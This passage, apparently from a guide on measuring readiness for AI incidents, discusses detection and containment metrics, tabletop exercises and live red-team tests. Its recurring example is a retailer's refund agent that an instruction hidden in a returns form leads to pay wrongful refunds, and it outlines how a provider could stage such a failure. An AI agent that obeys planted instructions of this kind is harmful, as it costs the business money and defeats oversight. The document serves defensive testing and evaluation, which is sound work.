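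Dropping censored observations makes the client look faster than it is. Counting each miss at the limit gives:

**(14 × 40 + 6 × 480) ÷ 20 = 172 minutes**

This is the average time a problem went unnoticed during the eight-hour watch, and the true mean time to detect cannot be lower. If staff would have found the six only when they read the ledger at the end of the month, the true mean would be measured in days.

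The mean for detected scenarios can get worse when the client improves. Suppose that the next year staff detect the same 14 scenarios as quickly as before, and also catch four of the six they had missed, after 300 minutes each. The mean for detected scenarios rises from 40 minutes to 98, so a manager whose bonus depended on it would have done better if staff had missed those four again. The mean for all 20 scenarios, which counts each miss as 480 minutes, falls from 172 to 136.

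The median avoids some of this trouble. With 20 scenarios, it is midway between the tenth and eleventh fastest detection times, and both are known because staff detected 14. If staff had detected nine, the provider could say only that the median was over eight hours. A curve showing the share of scenarios still undetected over time is better still, because it uses all 20 and needs no made-up detection time for the misses. If the provider has to end some scenarios early, perhaps because a real incident has started, the Kaplan–Meier method can account for the shorter observation time, as it does in medical research when patients leave a trial.

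An average time to contain can leave out even more scenarios than an average time to detect. The six undetected scenarios have no containment time, and some of the 14 detected ones may still have been running when the provider stopped watching. The average would then cover only the incidents that the client handled best.

### How harm grows with delay

If an agent keeps doing damage at a steady rate until someone stops it, then:

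**Harm = harmful actions per hour × hours until containment**

The count of hours starts at the first harmful event, so it includes the time to detect and the time to contain. The refund agent made its 40 wrongful payments over 200 minutes, or 12 an hour. Containing it half an hour sooner would have prevented six of them.

That rate depended on people typing into a chat window. An attacker with a script could make requests much faster, and an agent that approved one every two seconds would pay 1,800 refunds an hour. CrowdStrike's *Red Team vs Blue Team Defined* recommends a "1-10-60 rule", under which a team detects an intrusion in under a minute, assesses the risk within ten minutes and ejects the attacker in less than an hour. Few retailers' finance teams could meet it, and even a team that did could pay almost 1,800 refunds before stopping the scripted attack.

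The table compares faster staff with an automatic limit, again using invented figures.

| Case | Wrongful refunds per hour | Time until containment | Total wrongful refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers typing, no limit | 12 | 200 minutes | 40 |
| Script, no limit, one-hour response | 1,800 | 60 minutes | 1,800 |
| Script, no limit, exceptionally fast response | 1,800 | 11 minutes | 330 |
| Script, limit of 20 refunds an hour, slow response | At most 20 | 200 minutes | At most 67 |

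The slow team with a limit does far better than the fast team without one. When agents act in seconds, starting a meeting ten minutes sooner helps far less than a rule in the payments system that applies automatically. AIUC suggests that financial institutions record the maximum value and speed of the transactions an agent is authorised to make. A provider could multiply that speed by the response times it measured to show the client the worst case, without letting a live attack run at full speed.

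An hourly cap on refunds would make honest customers wait for their money in the week after Christmas. An attacker who learns the cap can also stay just under it for months, and the loss then depends again on whether somebody reads the ledger. CISA's testers found a similar gap when they tried to send a gigabyte of mock sensitive data out of the organisation. A filter probably blocked the first attempt, so they sent the data in 100-megabyte blocks, which got through. A limit on the size of each refund would have the same weakness unless the retailer also capped the total.

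The defenders responded to the data theft hours later by blocking the web domain the testers were using and removing their access to the compromised machine, but the data had already gone. A provider that scored only detection and containment would give the organisation two passes. Here, a score should show whether the testers could still achieve their goals after the defenders had detected them, a question included in MCSI's *How can CISOs make sense of Cyber Red Team results?* (2022).

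The formula also assumes that every action does the same amount of harm. An agent that deletes a database does nearly all of its damage in the first second, and a quick response can only prevent further deletions. In that scenario, what the agent is permitted to delete and how old the last backup is matter more to the client than response speed.

### Whom to tell, and whether the stop works

Escalation is harder to score than speed because somebody has to decide what the right call would have been. Simurge, which sells exercises with an AI attacker, scores whether junior analysts hand a problem to senior ones at the right moment, how often they escalate wrongly and whether the team follows its written procedure. The provider should write down the right decisions before the exercise, or it will be tempted to treat any decision that ended well as correct.

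The right answer depends on who holds authority. Nelson and colleagues note that an organisation's leadership may have the power to decide on high-impact steps such as shutting down critical services. If only the finance director may suspend refunds, an analyst who tells the support supervisor within a minute has acted quickly but hasn't reached the person who can suspend them. Rapid7 lists approval bottlenecks among the reasons organisations that detect threats quickly can be slow to contain them. The score should also count needless escalations, because a finance director who gets repeated calls about sales promotions may stop answering.

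Time to notify is measured from when the client recognises the incident, because legal deadlines often start then. EU data protection law, for example, generally gives an organisation 72 hours after it becomes aware of a personal-data breach to tell the regulator. A client that took three weeks to notice a leak but reported it the next morning would meet that deadline, so time to notify means little without time to detect.

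A stop mechanism passes only if the harmful actions end. At the retailer, queued refunds kept going out for half an hour after the engineer cut the agent off. A provider would need to check the payments ledger to catch this, because the agent's status page would have indicated a successful stop.

The agent may also start misbehaving again once staff switch it back on. Adobe has a separate measure for this, time to eviction, which runs until the defenders have removed every foothold the attacker left. For the refund agent, a foothold could be the instruction hidden in a returns form. A thorough stop test therefore includes a restart, because if the form is still in the system, the agent may read it and begin paying again.

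### Why a good score may not carry over

The provider chose the 20 scenarios, and its choice can change the score more than the client's performance does. The Wilson interval does not account for this, because it assumes the scenarios are random draws from the incidents the client will face.

Suppose 12 of the 20 scenarios were attacks and staff detected them all, while the other eight were failures without an attacker and staff detected two. The total is still 14. With 15 attacks and five failures, the same staff would be expected to score about 81%, and with five attacks and 15 failures, about 44%. Nobody knows what mix of incidents the retailer will meet, so neither mix is the correct one. Most of the cases of actual harm that Wang and colleagues examined involved no attacker, so a provider that stages only attacks could greatly overstate how well this client detects incidents. Separate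 results for each kind of scenario would give the client something to act on, although with eight scenarios in a group the intervals become very wide.

Counting near-copies as separate scenarios adds another error. Twenty versions of one forged receipt are closer to one scenario than to twenty, so an interval calculated with *n* = 20 would be much too narrow.

Staff may also know that a test is under way. CISA (2024) describes SILENTSHIELD assessments, which begin with a long, unannounced simulated attack and measure how long an attacker could have stayed on the network. SCYTHE, which makes attack-simulation software, reports detection times of 6, 9 and 17 minutes on three machines in an exercise where attackers and defenders worked together, and says the times would be different in a red team engagement. Twenty scenarios in a month would make any team suspicious, even without a warning.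 The provider can partly check for this by comparing the first few scenarios with the last few. The early ones probably better reflect how the team performs on a normal day.

Scenarios also vary in difficulty. Adobe found its own response times hard to compare until it rated each stage of an attack from 1 to 5, based on the type of weakness exploited and the tools, skill and time required. Those factors fit an intruder better than a malfunctioning agent. For the refund agent, difficulty depends more on how closely the harm resembles normal business. Forty bad refunds spread over a week of 4,000 good ones are much harder to spot than 40 in a row. Providers have a reason to make scenarios easy if they hope for a renewal and hard if they also sell monitoring, so whoever sets the difficulty should publish it with the response times.

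Finally, clients can learn to score well without becoming better prepared for a real incident. CSO Online's *The tabletop exercise grows up* (2026), whose authors are developing products for such exercises, concedes that faster response times may only mean "the team is getting better at the simulation". If the clock stops when an analyst acknowledges an alert, analysts will learn to acknowledge alerts quickly. Scenarios that the staff haven't seen reduce the problem but make this year's score harder to compare with last year's. I would repeat a few scenarios each year to track the trend and give more weight to the new ones.

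### Maturity ratings and single scores

Many clients receive a level or a grade instead of times. US federal agencies are a well-documented example because the law requires a yearly evaluation of their information security. CISA's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) sets out five maturity levels: Ad Hoc, Defined, Consistently Implemented, Managed and Measurable, and Optimized. Evaluators assign one level for incident detection and another for incident handling, then judge whether the whole incident-response programme is effective. The same metrics were used for fiscal year 2026, according to Treasury OIG's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026).

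The levels mostly describe procedures. An agency reaches Defined by having written policies and Consistently Implemented by following them. Performance measures first appear at the fourth level, where the agency must monitor how well its detection and handling work and collect the data reproducibly. The criteria for that level set no maximum time to detect, so an agency that detects incidents slowly could still meet this part of the criteria if it measures its performance accurately.

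Maturity ratings do have advantages. A board that can't study 20 timelines can still ask why incident handling has stayed at the second level for three years. Evaluators can also apply the same scale to a large department and a tiny council, and check things that a handful of scenarios would miss, such as whether the organisation has a containment strategy for each main type of incident.

Treating the levels as quantities is misleading. NIST's measurement guide explains that the 3 in "level 3" stands for a set of qualities and has no numerical value outside the assessment. Moving from level 2 to level 4 does not make a client twice as ready, and an average of 3.4 across departments has no clear meaning. A single verdict is even less informative, because it does not show which part to fix. In an audit of the US health department, HHS OIG reported that the core metrics were at Consistently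 Implemented and the supplemental ones at Ad Hoc, and the overall result was "Not Effective".

Commercial scores are harder to interpret because the seller chooses the components. The *Cyber Workforce Benchmark Report* (Blythe and Cavalencia, 2025) describes the Resilience Score of Immersive, which sells cybersecurity training and exercises. The score combines skills, practices, decision-making, coverage of security frameworks and adaptability to new threats. According to Security Informed, customers must own the relevant product to be evaluated on each component, so a score may partly reflect what the client has bought. The average score fell by 3% in a year, but a board could not tell from that whether staff had become slower or had just practised different things.

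Immersive also describes one of its headline figures, 29 hours, inconsistently. Blythe and Cavalencia give it on one page as the "average incident containment time" and elsewhere as the time participants took to complete a simulation. The press release, Immersive's *Overconfidence Is the New Cyber Risk* (2025), attributes "29 hours to containment" to "real-world data". The time taken to complete an exercise isn't the time taken to contain an incident, so the 29 hours isn't a valid benchmark for the retailer's 65 minutes.

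Blythe and Cavalencia are nonetheless right that boards should stop accepting training completion rates and exercise attendance, which measure activity. They argue that boards should instead see the accuracy and speed of decisions and the times to detect and contain. If a board insists on one number, a loss in a named scenario is better than an index. If refunds average £50, the retailer's directors could learn that the agent gave away £2,000 before anyone stopped it, and that a scripted attack could have cost £300,000 over the same 200 minutes. They could see the case for a limit from those figures, without a maturity model.

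## Discussion exercises with the client's staff

The quickest way to find out who at the retailer can suspend refunds is to gather everyone who might have that power and ask. In a tabletop exercise, the provider asks staff questions like this about each stage of an incident in turn. Because staff only discuss what they would do, the exercise can't measure how long they would actually take to detect or contain an incident, but the provider can still score their decisions about whom to tell.

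### Planning the session

The planner starts with objectives, because they determine who has to attend. A usable objective for the retailer would be to establish who can stop the refund agent at the weekend, whereas "Test our response to an AI incident" is too vague. In ITPro's *Simulating attacks*, Stephanie Albertina-Wright of the security company Palo Alto Networks advises clients to have a response plan before they start, since the exercise should test a plan rather than build one. That may be too strict for AI incidents, because an exercise could quickly show a retailer whose only plan covers data breaches that it has none for an agent that overpays.

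An AI incident involves more departments than most security incidents. Canary Trap, a security firm, describes a scenario in which a user discovers that an AI agent will hand over other people's data. Engineers have to work out what the agent can reach while security staff investigate, lawyers judge the exposure and the communications team drafts a message to customers. Executives have to make decisions before they have all the facts. The retailer would also need to involve its head of payments.

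The facilitator then releases the injects one at a time, in the order staff would receive the information in a real incident. A rise in refunds on the day of a sales promotion is a better first inject than a statement that the agent is paying refunds on forged receipts, because staff then have to recognise the problem themselves, which is the hardest part.

Observers take notes because the facilitator is too busy asking questions and keeping time. They listen for assumptions as well as decisions. For example, the support supervisor and the payments manager may each assume the other would ring the bank.

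The report lists each gap as a task with an owner and a deadline. "The head of payments will give the on-call engineer authority to stop the agent by 1 March" is a better entry than "Weekend authority is unclear" because a provider can check whether it was done. Dave Harvey of KPMG told ITPro that an exercise without this kind of follow-up is a one-off event that improves nothing. Providers quoted in the same article suggest a session at least once a year, or every three to six months after major changes. Replacing the model behind the refund agent would count as a major change.

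### CISA's exercises in 2024

CISA ran two of the best-documented early exercises on AI incidents. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the CISA unit that plans with private companies, led the first, a four-hour session on 13 June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. More than 50 AI experts took part, from government and from companies such as OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. CISA called the exercise the federal government's first tabletop with the private sector on AI security incidents.

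The scenario was a cyberattack on an AI-enabled system. CISA kept the details private at the time but later posted the first exercise's scenario online. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the objectives of both exercises, which were to find opportunities to share information, examine how companies respond to a multistage AI incident, identify weaknesses in response plans, and learn what government and industry need from each other. These objectives mostly concern how organisations work together, so a company could have contributed a lot to the discussion without learning whether its own staff would notice an attack.

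The second exercise, later in 2024, brought more than 90 experts to the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. This time the financial sector also took part. CISA used the session to test a draft of its playbook, a guide to cooperation during AI incidents, with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. This was a good use of the session, because people who have to follow a draft procedure find gaps that its writers miss.

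CISA published little about what the exercises found. The clearest result appears in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), in which Clayton Romans, a CISA official, said the first session had helped the agency work out whom to contact at companies during an AI incident, and companies work out whom to contact in government. A tabletop exercise can reliably establish a modest finding like this. In CISA's press release, the companies praise the collaboration but don't name a procedure that failed.

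According to CISA, the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (January 2025) explains how companies can voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what CISA may do with that information. The playbook could help the retailer report an attack on its refund agent, but the retailer would need its own plan for stopping the agent.

CISA promised to update the playbook regularly, but the unit responsible, the JCDC, soon shrank. When a contract with the technology firm ICF expired in July 2025, the JCDC went from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10, according to people who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive. In September 2025, CISA's page on the exercises still listed only two and described the playbook as something CISA would write.

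Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that by May 2026 CISA had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025 and had not replaced its chief AI officer. One industry source said the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Participants in the first exercise had settled much the same question two years earlier. Contact lists go out of date whenever people leave, and the retailer would have the same problem if its head of payments resigned a month after a successful tabletop exercise.

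Other parts of the information-sharing system are also uncertain. In February 2026, a planned national centre for sharing AI security information was still under discussion and had no known completion date (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). The 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat information was close to expiring in November (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). Geller found that CISA was missing from public discussions of the new group (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

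But the agency has continued its AI work. In May it was planning to hire more than 300 people, and in October it and the National Security Agency led new voluntary guidance on securing the isolated environments where developers test advanced models (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*).

### A one-hour exercise from Australia

The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026), a free guide from an Australian government body, is for organisations with far fewer resources. It recommends three to five participants, including the facilitator, who need not be senior or know anything about AI. The one-hour session has ten minutes for the briefing, ten for a first discussion, thirty for injects and ten for agreeing on actions. Participants first see the scenario on the day.

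The guide offers three scenarios: a chatbot called Sam that misleads customers, a recruitment tool that may discriminate, and a grant application in which generative AI has produced inaccurate citations. None of them depends on an attacker, whereas CISA's exercises were about cybersecurity. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, has designed its own 60-minute AI tabletops. It reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents in a 2021 analysis were unintentional. Those incidents came from media reports and predate today's agents, so the current share may be quite different.

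The guide tells facilitators to use its injects as written. The version of the Sam scenario below replaces them with invented ones so that it can be set at the retailer.

The first sign is an email from a customer, who writes that Sam told her she had 60 days to return a coat, but the retailer refused her refund on day 45 because the limit is 30. The support manager says she would check the policy. The guide's follow-up questions are which policy she means, who owns it and where it is recorded. The legal team owns the returns policy, but nobody is responsible for what Sam tells customers about it.

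Twenty minutes in, the facilitator announces that six more customers have sent screenshots of the same promise. Somebody suggests switching Sam off. The support manager thinks the IT team can do this, but the IT team thinks only the supplier can, and nobody has the supplier's weekend number. Switching Sam off would also overwhelm the phone lines, because Sam handles most enquiries.

Thirty-five minutes in, a journalist asks how many customers received the wrong advice. The communications manager wants to apologise today. The lawyer fears that an apology would admit liability before anyone knows the cost, although the Air Canada ruling suggests that the retailer may have to honour Sam's promises anyway. The retailer could count the affected customers from the chat logs, but it has promised in its privacy notice to delete them after thirty days. The lawyer has to reconcile this duty to delete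 personal data with a duty to preserve evidence.

By minute 50 the team has decided to restrict Sam to tracking orders, honour every sixty-day promise it can find and pause deletion of the relevant chats while the lawyer takes advice. According to the guide, teams should finish with up to three priority issues and one to three actions they could realistically make progress on within a few months. Here the actions might be to appoint an owner for Sam's answers and get a weekend contact at the supplier.

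The National AI Centre also tells facilitators to steer discussion away from how the AI works. This keeps an hour with non-specialists on track, but it can hide a serious problem. The team's decision depends on somebody being able to restrict Sam to order tracking, and only an engineer would know whether that is possible. With one person facilitating, the small group has at most four places left for security, engineering, legal, communications and management, and the engineer is easy to leave out of a meeting about governance. It would be worth inviting one anyway and, after every proposed fix, asking, "Can we do that, and how do you know?"

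### What a paid provider adds

A client mainly pays for a scenario about its own business. Adam Harrison of FTI Consulting told ITPro that exercises which are too generic or too easy soon lose the audience's interest. A provider could base the retailer's scenario on the refund agent's actual permissions and last year's complaints, so that nobody could say it would never happen there.

An outside facilitator can also ask awkward questions more freely. Anyone on the staff can run the Australian exercise, but a junior employee may hesitate to tell the finance director that asking for a briefing isn't a decision. The provider's staff can also play outsiders, such as a reporter on deadline or a regulator asking when the company first knew of the incident. Sygnia, a security company, uses ransomware scenarios to make executives decide how much to say publicly and work out what each country's law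 requires them to disclose.

Clients have little evidence for comparing these services because providers and clients usually keep the results private. The nearest thing to a published example comes from RAND Europe, a non-profit research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which RAND developed with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a simulated AI emergency. The exercises used RAND's "Day After" method, named after RAND exercises of the 1990s in which players made decisions in a future crisis, then returned to the present to discuss what preparation would have helped.

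A company could easily adopt that last step. The findings apply less well to a company, because the participants were policymakers playing somebody else's role. At the retailer, the finance director should play their own role, since the purpose is to learn what they believe they are allowed to do.

Some vendors now use AI to run parts of the exercise. Exigence sells AI-assisted tabletops with ready-made scenarios, guided steps and role-specific injects, and advertises that they scale to tens of thousands of people. Its claim of use across "hundreds of thousands of incidents" refers to its incident-management software, so it is not evidence that the exercises work. Others besides vendors also use AI to help with scenarios; the Australian guide, for example, discloses that AI helped generate its concepts.

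Software like this could give every support agent at the retailer a turn at spotting forged receipts, which no human facilitator has time to do. It is less suited to questions of authority. The gap in the Sam exercise came to light because the support manager and the IT team heard each other's answers, which might never have happened if each had answered a chatbot separately. An AI facilitator might also accept a confident reply that a person who knew the company would question. The client should find out where the vendor stores the transcript, since a good exercise exposes the client's weaknesses.

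### Which answers to trust

Answers in a tabletop exercise are good evidence of how an organisation has arranged its response. If two managers name different people as having the authority to stop the refund agent, their disagreement is itself the problem and needs no further test to confirm it. The same is true of missing contacts. Ian West and Keith Gologorsky write in *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on government cybersecurity, that exercises had revealed people inside and outside their organisation whom the documented workflow left out. Tabletops also easily expose conflicting legal duties, because they bring together the lawyer and the engineer, who are rarely in the same room.

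Answers about what people or machines would do are much weaker evidence. An analyst who says "I'd investigate that alert" is making a prediction. It is probably a flattering one, because the facilitator has just pointed out the alert and so everyone knows it matters.

| Question for the retailer | What the tabletop provides | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend refunds? | A name, or a disagreement | Whether that person answers the phone on a Sunday |
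| Would monitoring catch the overpayments? | An alert that the facilitator reads out | Whether any alert would fire |
| Would an analyst recognise the problem? | The analyst's opinion | What the analyst does with forty other alerts waiting |
| Does the stop control work? | An engineer's assurance | Whether queued refunds keep going out |

A tabletop exercise would have badly misled the retailer about the item in the last row. The engineer would have said "I'd cut it off", and everyone would have moved on to the press statement without thinking of the refunds still in the queue.

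A provider can narrow these gaps a little by asking for proof during the session. The on-call engineer could open the monitoring dashboard and point to the rule that would trigger an alert, or call the supplier's emergency number to see whether anyone answers. Even these small checks need care in a session that promises not to assign blame. The National AI Centre tells participants that the exercise is about learning, not assessment, and staff who suspect the provider is grading them will be slower to admit that they don't know who owns the policy.

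The main argument for tabletops is that they take little time and money. An hour-long exercise with five people uses five hours of staff time, and the Australian materials are free. Even CISA's first exercise took only a little over 200 hours of participants' time, not counting preparation. Tabletops also let staff safely discuss events that would be too harmful to cause in a live test, such as the retailer losing its whole customer database.

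Tabletop exercises can also involve the people whose decisions matter most. A finance director is unlikely to be watching the refund queue when a provider stages an unannounced attack, but may agree to an hour's discussion. Travis Deforge of Abacus Group, an IT company, told ITPro that busy calendars make it difficult to find time for two one-hour sessions.

For most clients it makes sense to hold the discussion first and fix the problems it reveals before paying for a live test. A discussion can reveal basic gaps, such as nobody having the supplier's weekend number, more cheaply than a staged attack on working systems.

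## Live tests on working organisations

Finance has the most developed rules for unannounced live tests. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires certain financial firms to undergo "threat-led penetration testing" at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide*. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the details and follows TIBER-EU, a testing framework from the European Central Bank (ECB).

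Despite its name, this test also measures readiness, because it covers the firm's people and procedures as well as its systems. By default, the rules apply to firms including systemically important banks and payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Regulators can exempt a firm whose risks don't justify a test. In Britain, the Bank of England and the other financial regulators run a similar programme called CBEST. Neither scheme covers the retailer, but it could use the same method.

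### Who knows about the test

| Role in the EU rules | Who fills it | Knows about the test? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-intelligence provider | An outside firm that researches likely attackers and proposes scenarios | Yes |
| Red team | Outside testers at least every third time; otherwise the firm may use its own staff | Yes |
| Control team | A few senior people at the firm, who manage the test | Yes |
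| Blue team | The staff and suppliers who defend the firm's systems | No |
| Test managers | Staff of the regulator, who oversee the test | Yes |

The Commission wants the test kept secret because staff who knew about it would be more alert than usual. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* page describes the control team as the only people in the firm who know, but the Commission's rules also allow the board to know. The test therefore gives little evidence of how directors would react to unexpected bad news.

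If the defenders notice the attack and escalate it as a real incident, the control team also has to contain the escalation where necessary. This protects the public, because a bank that believed it was under attack might shut down a payments service. But it can also cut off the part of the response that involves customers, regulators and other companies. A client that wants to measure time to notify needs to decide beforehand how far a warning may travel before the control team intercepts it.

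### From scope to replay

The preparation phase starts when the regulator notifies the firm, which then has six months to submit a document listing the business functions the test will cover. The threat-intelligence provider typically researches for about four weeks. The control team's leader then chooses at least three scenarios.

The red team must have at least 12 weeks for the attack itself, and it reports to the control team and the regulator every week. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as information or access to a system. Without this help, one strong defence could end the test before anyone learned how well the others worked.

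In the closure phase, the control team's leader tells the defenders that they have been in a test. The testers have four weeks to write their report, and the defenders must submit a report listing the steps they detected and the matching log entries. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, both sides replay what they did. In an exercise known as purple teaming, they also work together on weaknesses the test revealed and on anything it could not cover. The ECB made purple teaming mandatory when it aligned TIBER-EU with DORA.

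The replay combines the two sides' timelines because each is incomplete on its own. At the retailer, it would show the first wrongful refund at 9:00 alongside the alert at 9:40, and the analyst could explain why a sales promotion had seemed reason enough to close the alert. The analyst may not remember that decision well after ten weeks, so the client should save the analyst's notes from the day.

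The required reports don't have to state the time to detect or contain, although it should be possible to work out both from the log entries. The regulator's attestation at the end lists the dates, the functions tested and whether the firm used its own testers, but not how well the firm did. Like the AIUC-1 certificate, it is better evidence that testing took place than that staff are ready.

Even a perfect result would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a bank detected all three of its scenarios, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate would run from 44% to 100%.

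### Who may run it

An external red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two more testers with two years each. Together, they must have worked on five earlier assignments. The firm must supply five references and have insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. One British supplier charges £1,800 a day for red teaming. At that rate, three people working full time for 12 weeks would cost £324,000, before the threat-intelligence provider's fee.

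The rules also address the risk that a consultancy will grade monitoring it helped to run. The threat-intelligence staff on a test must not do defensive work for the client at the same time, and the testers must not work for a threat-intelligence firm that does. In exceptional circumstances, the client can hire people who don't meet all the requirements if it takes steps to reduce the added risk and records them. Clients testing AI systems could need this exception, because few people are likely to have five years' experience of attacking AI agents.

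In Britain, firms use testers accredited by CREST. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change provider between tests, and says regulators will ask those that haven't to explain why.

### What live tests have found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 tests. Some firms had poorly tuned monitoring and were less able to detect an attack early or notice data leaving their networks. Others did not inspect network traffic well enough to tell an attacker's activity from ordinary business. Some helpdesks made few or no checks on callers' identities. The Bank's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024) also listed detection and response among the areas needing attention.

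The Bank counted 469 successful tactics in the 2025 tests, or about 36 per test, but doesn't publish how many failed, how many firms had each weakness, or how long any firm took to detect an attack. The findings show that these weaknesses exist at large financial firms, but not how common they are.

Firms in the 2025 programme also assessed their own threat-intelligence work and scored above their targets in every area. The Bank took this as a sign of well-established processes for detecting and analysing threats. Threat intelligence is only one part of detection, so the scores and the test findings could both be right. But a board that saw only the self-assessment would probably be too confident.

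CISA (2023) describes a 2022 test of a large critical-infrastructure organisation that would have done well in many ordinary penetration tests. The testers found nothing easy to exploit across more than three million internet addresses and could not crack the password of any of 610 service accounts. Yet when they staged 13 events designed to provoke a response, the organisation reported no reaction to ten of them. In the other three, antivirus software removed a file, somebody isolated a computer and sent it for forensic examination, and four users reported simulated ransomware. CISA's summary that the organisation did not detect the testers at all is slightly too harsh, but people clearly responded to only two of the 13 events.

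An unannounced test of a federal agency in 2023 went no better. After five months, CISA had to tell the agency's security team that the testers were there. Security software had quarantined several of the testers' tools, but the staff's daily routine did not always include checking those alerts. System administrators had spent weeks looking into strange network behaviour without the security team knowing. The same could happen at the retailer if support staff noticed odd refunds but never told the payments team.

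The federal agency's defenders were used to catching internal red teams that relied on particular methods, and they missed nearly everything an unfamiliar team did. This supports the Bank of England's advice to change providers. CISA then worked openly with the defenders for three months and reports that their response times improved, though it gives no figures.

In a test CISA described in 2024, another organisation defended itself better after CISA warned it of the weakness that had let the testers in. Over several weeks, the defenders cut off access until the testers had only four machines left. The testers and their contacts in the organisation then agreed that the defenders would stop blocking the testers and only report what they saw. This let the testers continue, but nobody could learn whether the defenders would have removed them completely.

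### The same test at two organisations

The most informative comparison comes from two CISA tests published together in August 2026. The testers used nearly identical methods at the same time on a government services organisation and a water utility. Both organisations had asked to be tested, according to *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026).

The government services organisation never noticed the testers. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, reports that its security staff were receiving thousands of false alarms, many rated more serious than the alerts the testers set off. Staff looked at some of the testers' alerts, but couldn't work out who owned the system involved and marked them as false. They had no written escalation procedures, so when they were unsure they waited.

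The water utility isolated three compromised computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). WaterISAC, which shares security information among water companies, credits the utility's knowledge of its normal activity and its defenders' authority to act quickly. It doesn't specify the starting point for these times, so the retailer can't compare them directly with its own 135 minutes to detect and 65 to contain.

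The utility's defenders contained the first three computers so quickly that the testers had to continue from an "assumed breach", in which the test proceeds as if an attacker had already got in. The testers then took full control of the network and could reach every employee's email. The fast containment was a success, but a score based only on those three computers would have missed the rest of the attack.

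With only two organisations, the comparison can't prove that clear authority made the difference, but it helps to show what a live test adds to a discussion. A tabletop exercise could easily have revealed that the first organisation had no written escalation procedures, though probably not what staff would do with one real alert among thousands of false ones.

These reports are also a selected group. Four of the five organisations had asked CISA to test them, and CISA chose which tests to publish.

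### Staging an agent's failure

None of these published tests included a staged failure by an AI system. To stage one at the retailer, the provider needs wrongful refunds that look real to staff but cost customers nothing.

The provider could open forty customer accounts over several months and buy goods with its own money. On the morning of the test, testers use those accounts to ask for refunds that the returns policy forbids. If the agent refuses, the control team changes a setting so that it approves refunds for those forty accounts only. The refunds go to the provider, which returns the money afterwards. Meanwhile, the agent serves real customers normally.

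Testing for a failure without an attacker needs a different set-up. The provider could show the agent an out-of-date returns policy, but only when it deals with the test accounts. The testers would ask politely for refunds on day 45, and the agent would pay the refunds. Security tools are unlikely to raise an alert, so this version tests whether anyone reads the chats or the refund ledger.

Having a small program issue the refunds in the agent's name would be simpler, and the provider could control exactly how many were issued and how fast. But this would leave no strange conversations for a supervisor to find, and the retailer's supervisor recognised the original problem by reading chats.

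An isolated copy of the agent would be safer still, but no staff would be watching it. Isolation can also fail, as it did in the 2026 incidents involving the testing firm Irregular.

The staff's response can also do harm, and the Commission's rules require the control team to consider disruption caused by the defenders as well as by the testers. At the retailer, the right response is to stop the agent, which would leave real customers waiting for refunds. The retailer can limit the disruption by running the test at a quiet hour and having people ready to handle refunds by hand. This is better than forbidding staff to stop the agent, because whether they stop it is one of the most important things to measure. The control team can restart the agent once the provider has checked that no more refunds are going out.

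### When to stop the test

Under the EU rules, the leader of the control team may suspend a test that risks damaging data or disrupting important services. The rules also list "scope and date kill switches" among the testers' duties and ban testers from deliberately interrupting critical functions.

People can decide fast enough to stop many attacks that unfold over weeks, but they may be too slow for an agent that can approve 1,800 refunds an hour. Several of the stop conditions therefore have to be automatic. The table lists a suggested set for the retailer.

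| Condition | What happens |
|---|---|
| Refunds to the test accounts reach £2,500 | The payments system blocks further refunds to them |
| The faulty policy reaches an account outside the test | The agent goes back to its normal settings |
| The agent tries to use a tool that is not part of the test | The provider's software cuts it off |
| A real incident begins | The control team ends the test and tells the staff |
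| Staff are about to call the police, the bank or customers | A control team member steps in |
| The provider can't reach anyone on the control team | The provider stops |
| The agreed finishing time arrives | The test settings expire |

These controls must not depend on the stop button that staff are supposed to use, because the test may reveal that the button doesn't work, and the provider would then need another way to end the refunds. If an automatic limit ends the scenario before anyone notices the refunds, the provider should record a missed detection, because the limit was added for the test and would not exist in a real incident.

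The provider still has to clean up after the refunds end. At the organisation CISA described in 2024, the testers first got in through a tool probably left over from an earlier outside security test. The Commission requires testers to remove such tools and delete any passwords they obtained. For an AI agent, the provider would also have to remove forged receipts, restore the correct returns policy and delete anything the agent had stored in memory about the test. Otherwise the agent might start overpaying again weeks later.

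### Who has to agree

Because the test puts the retailer's money and reputation at risk, its directors should approve it first, as a bank's board must approve the scope of a test under DORA. The retailer's payment processor also needs to agree, because forty suspicious refunds could trigger the processor's fraud controls. Real customers can't sensibly agree to a secret test, which is a good reason to keep them and their conversations out of it.

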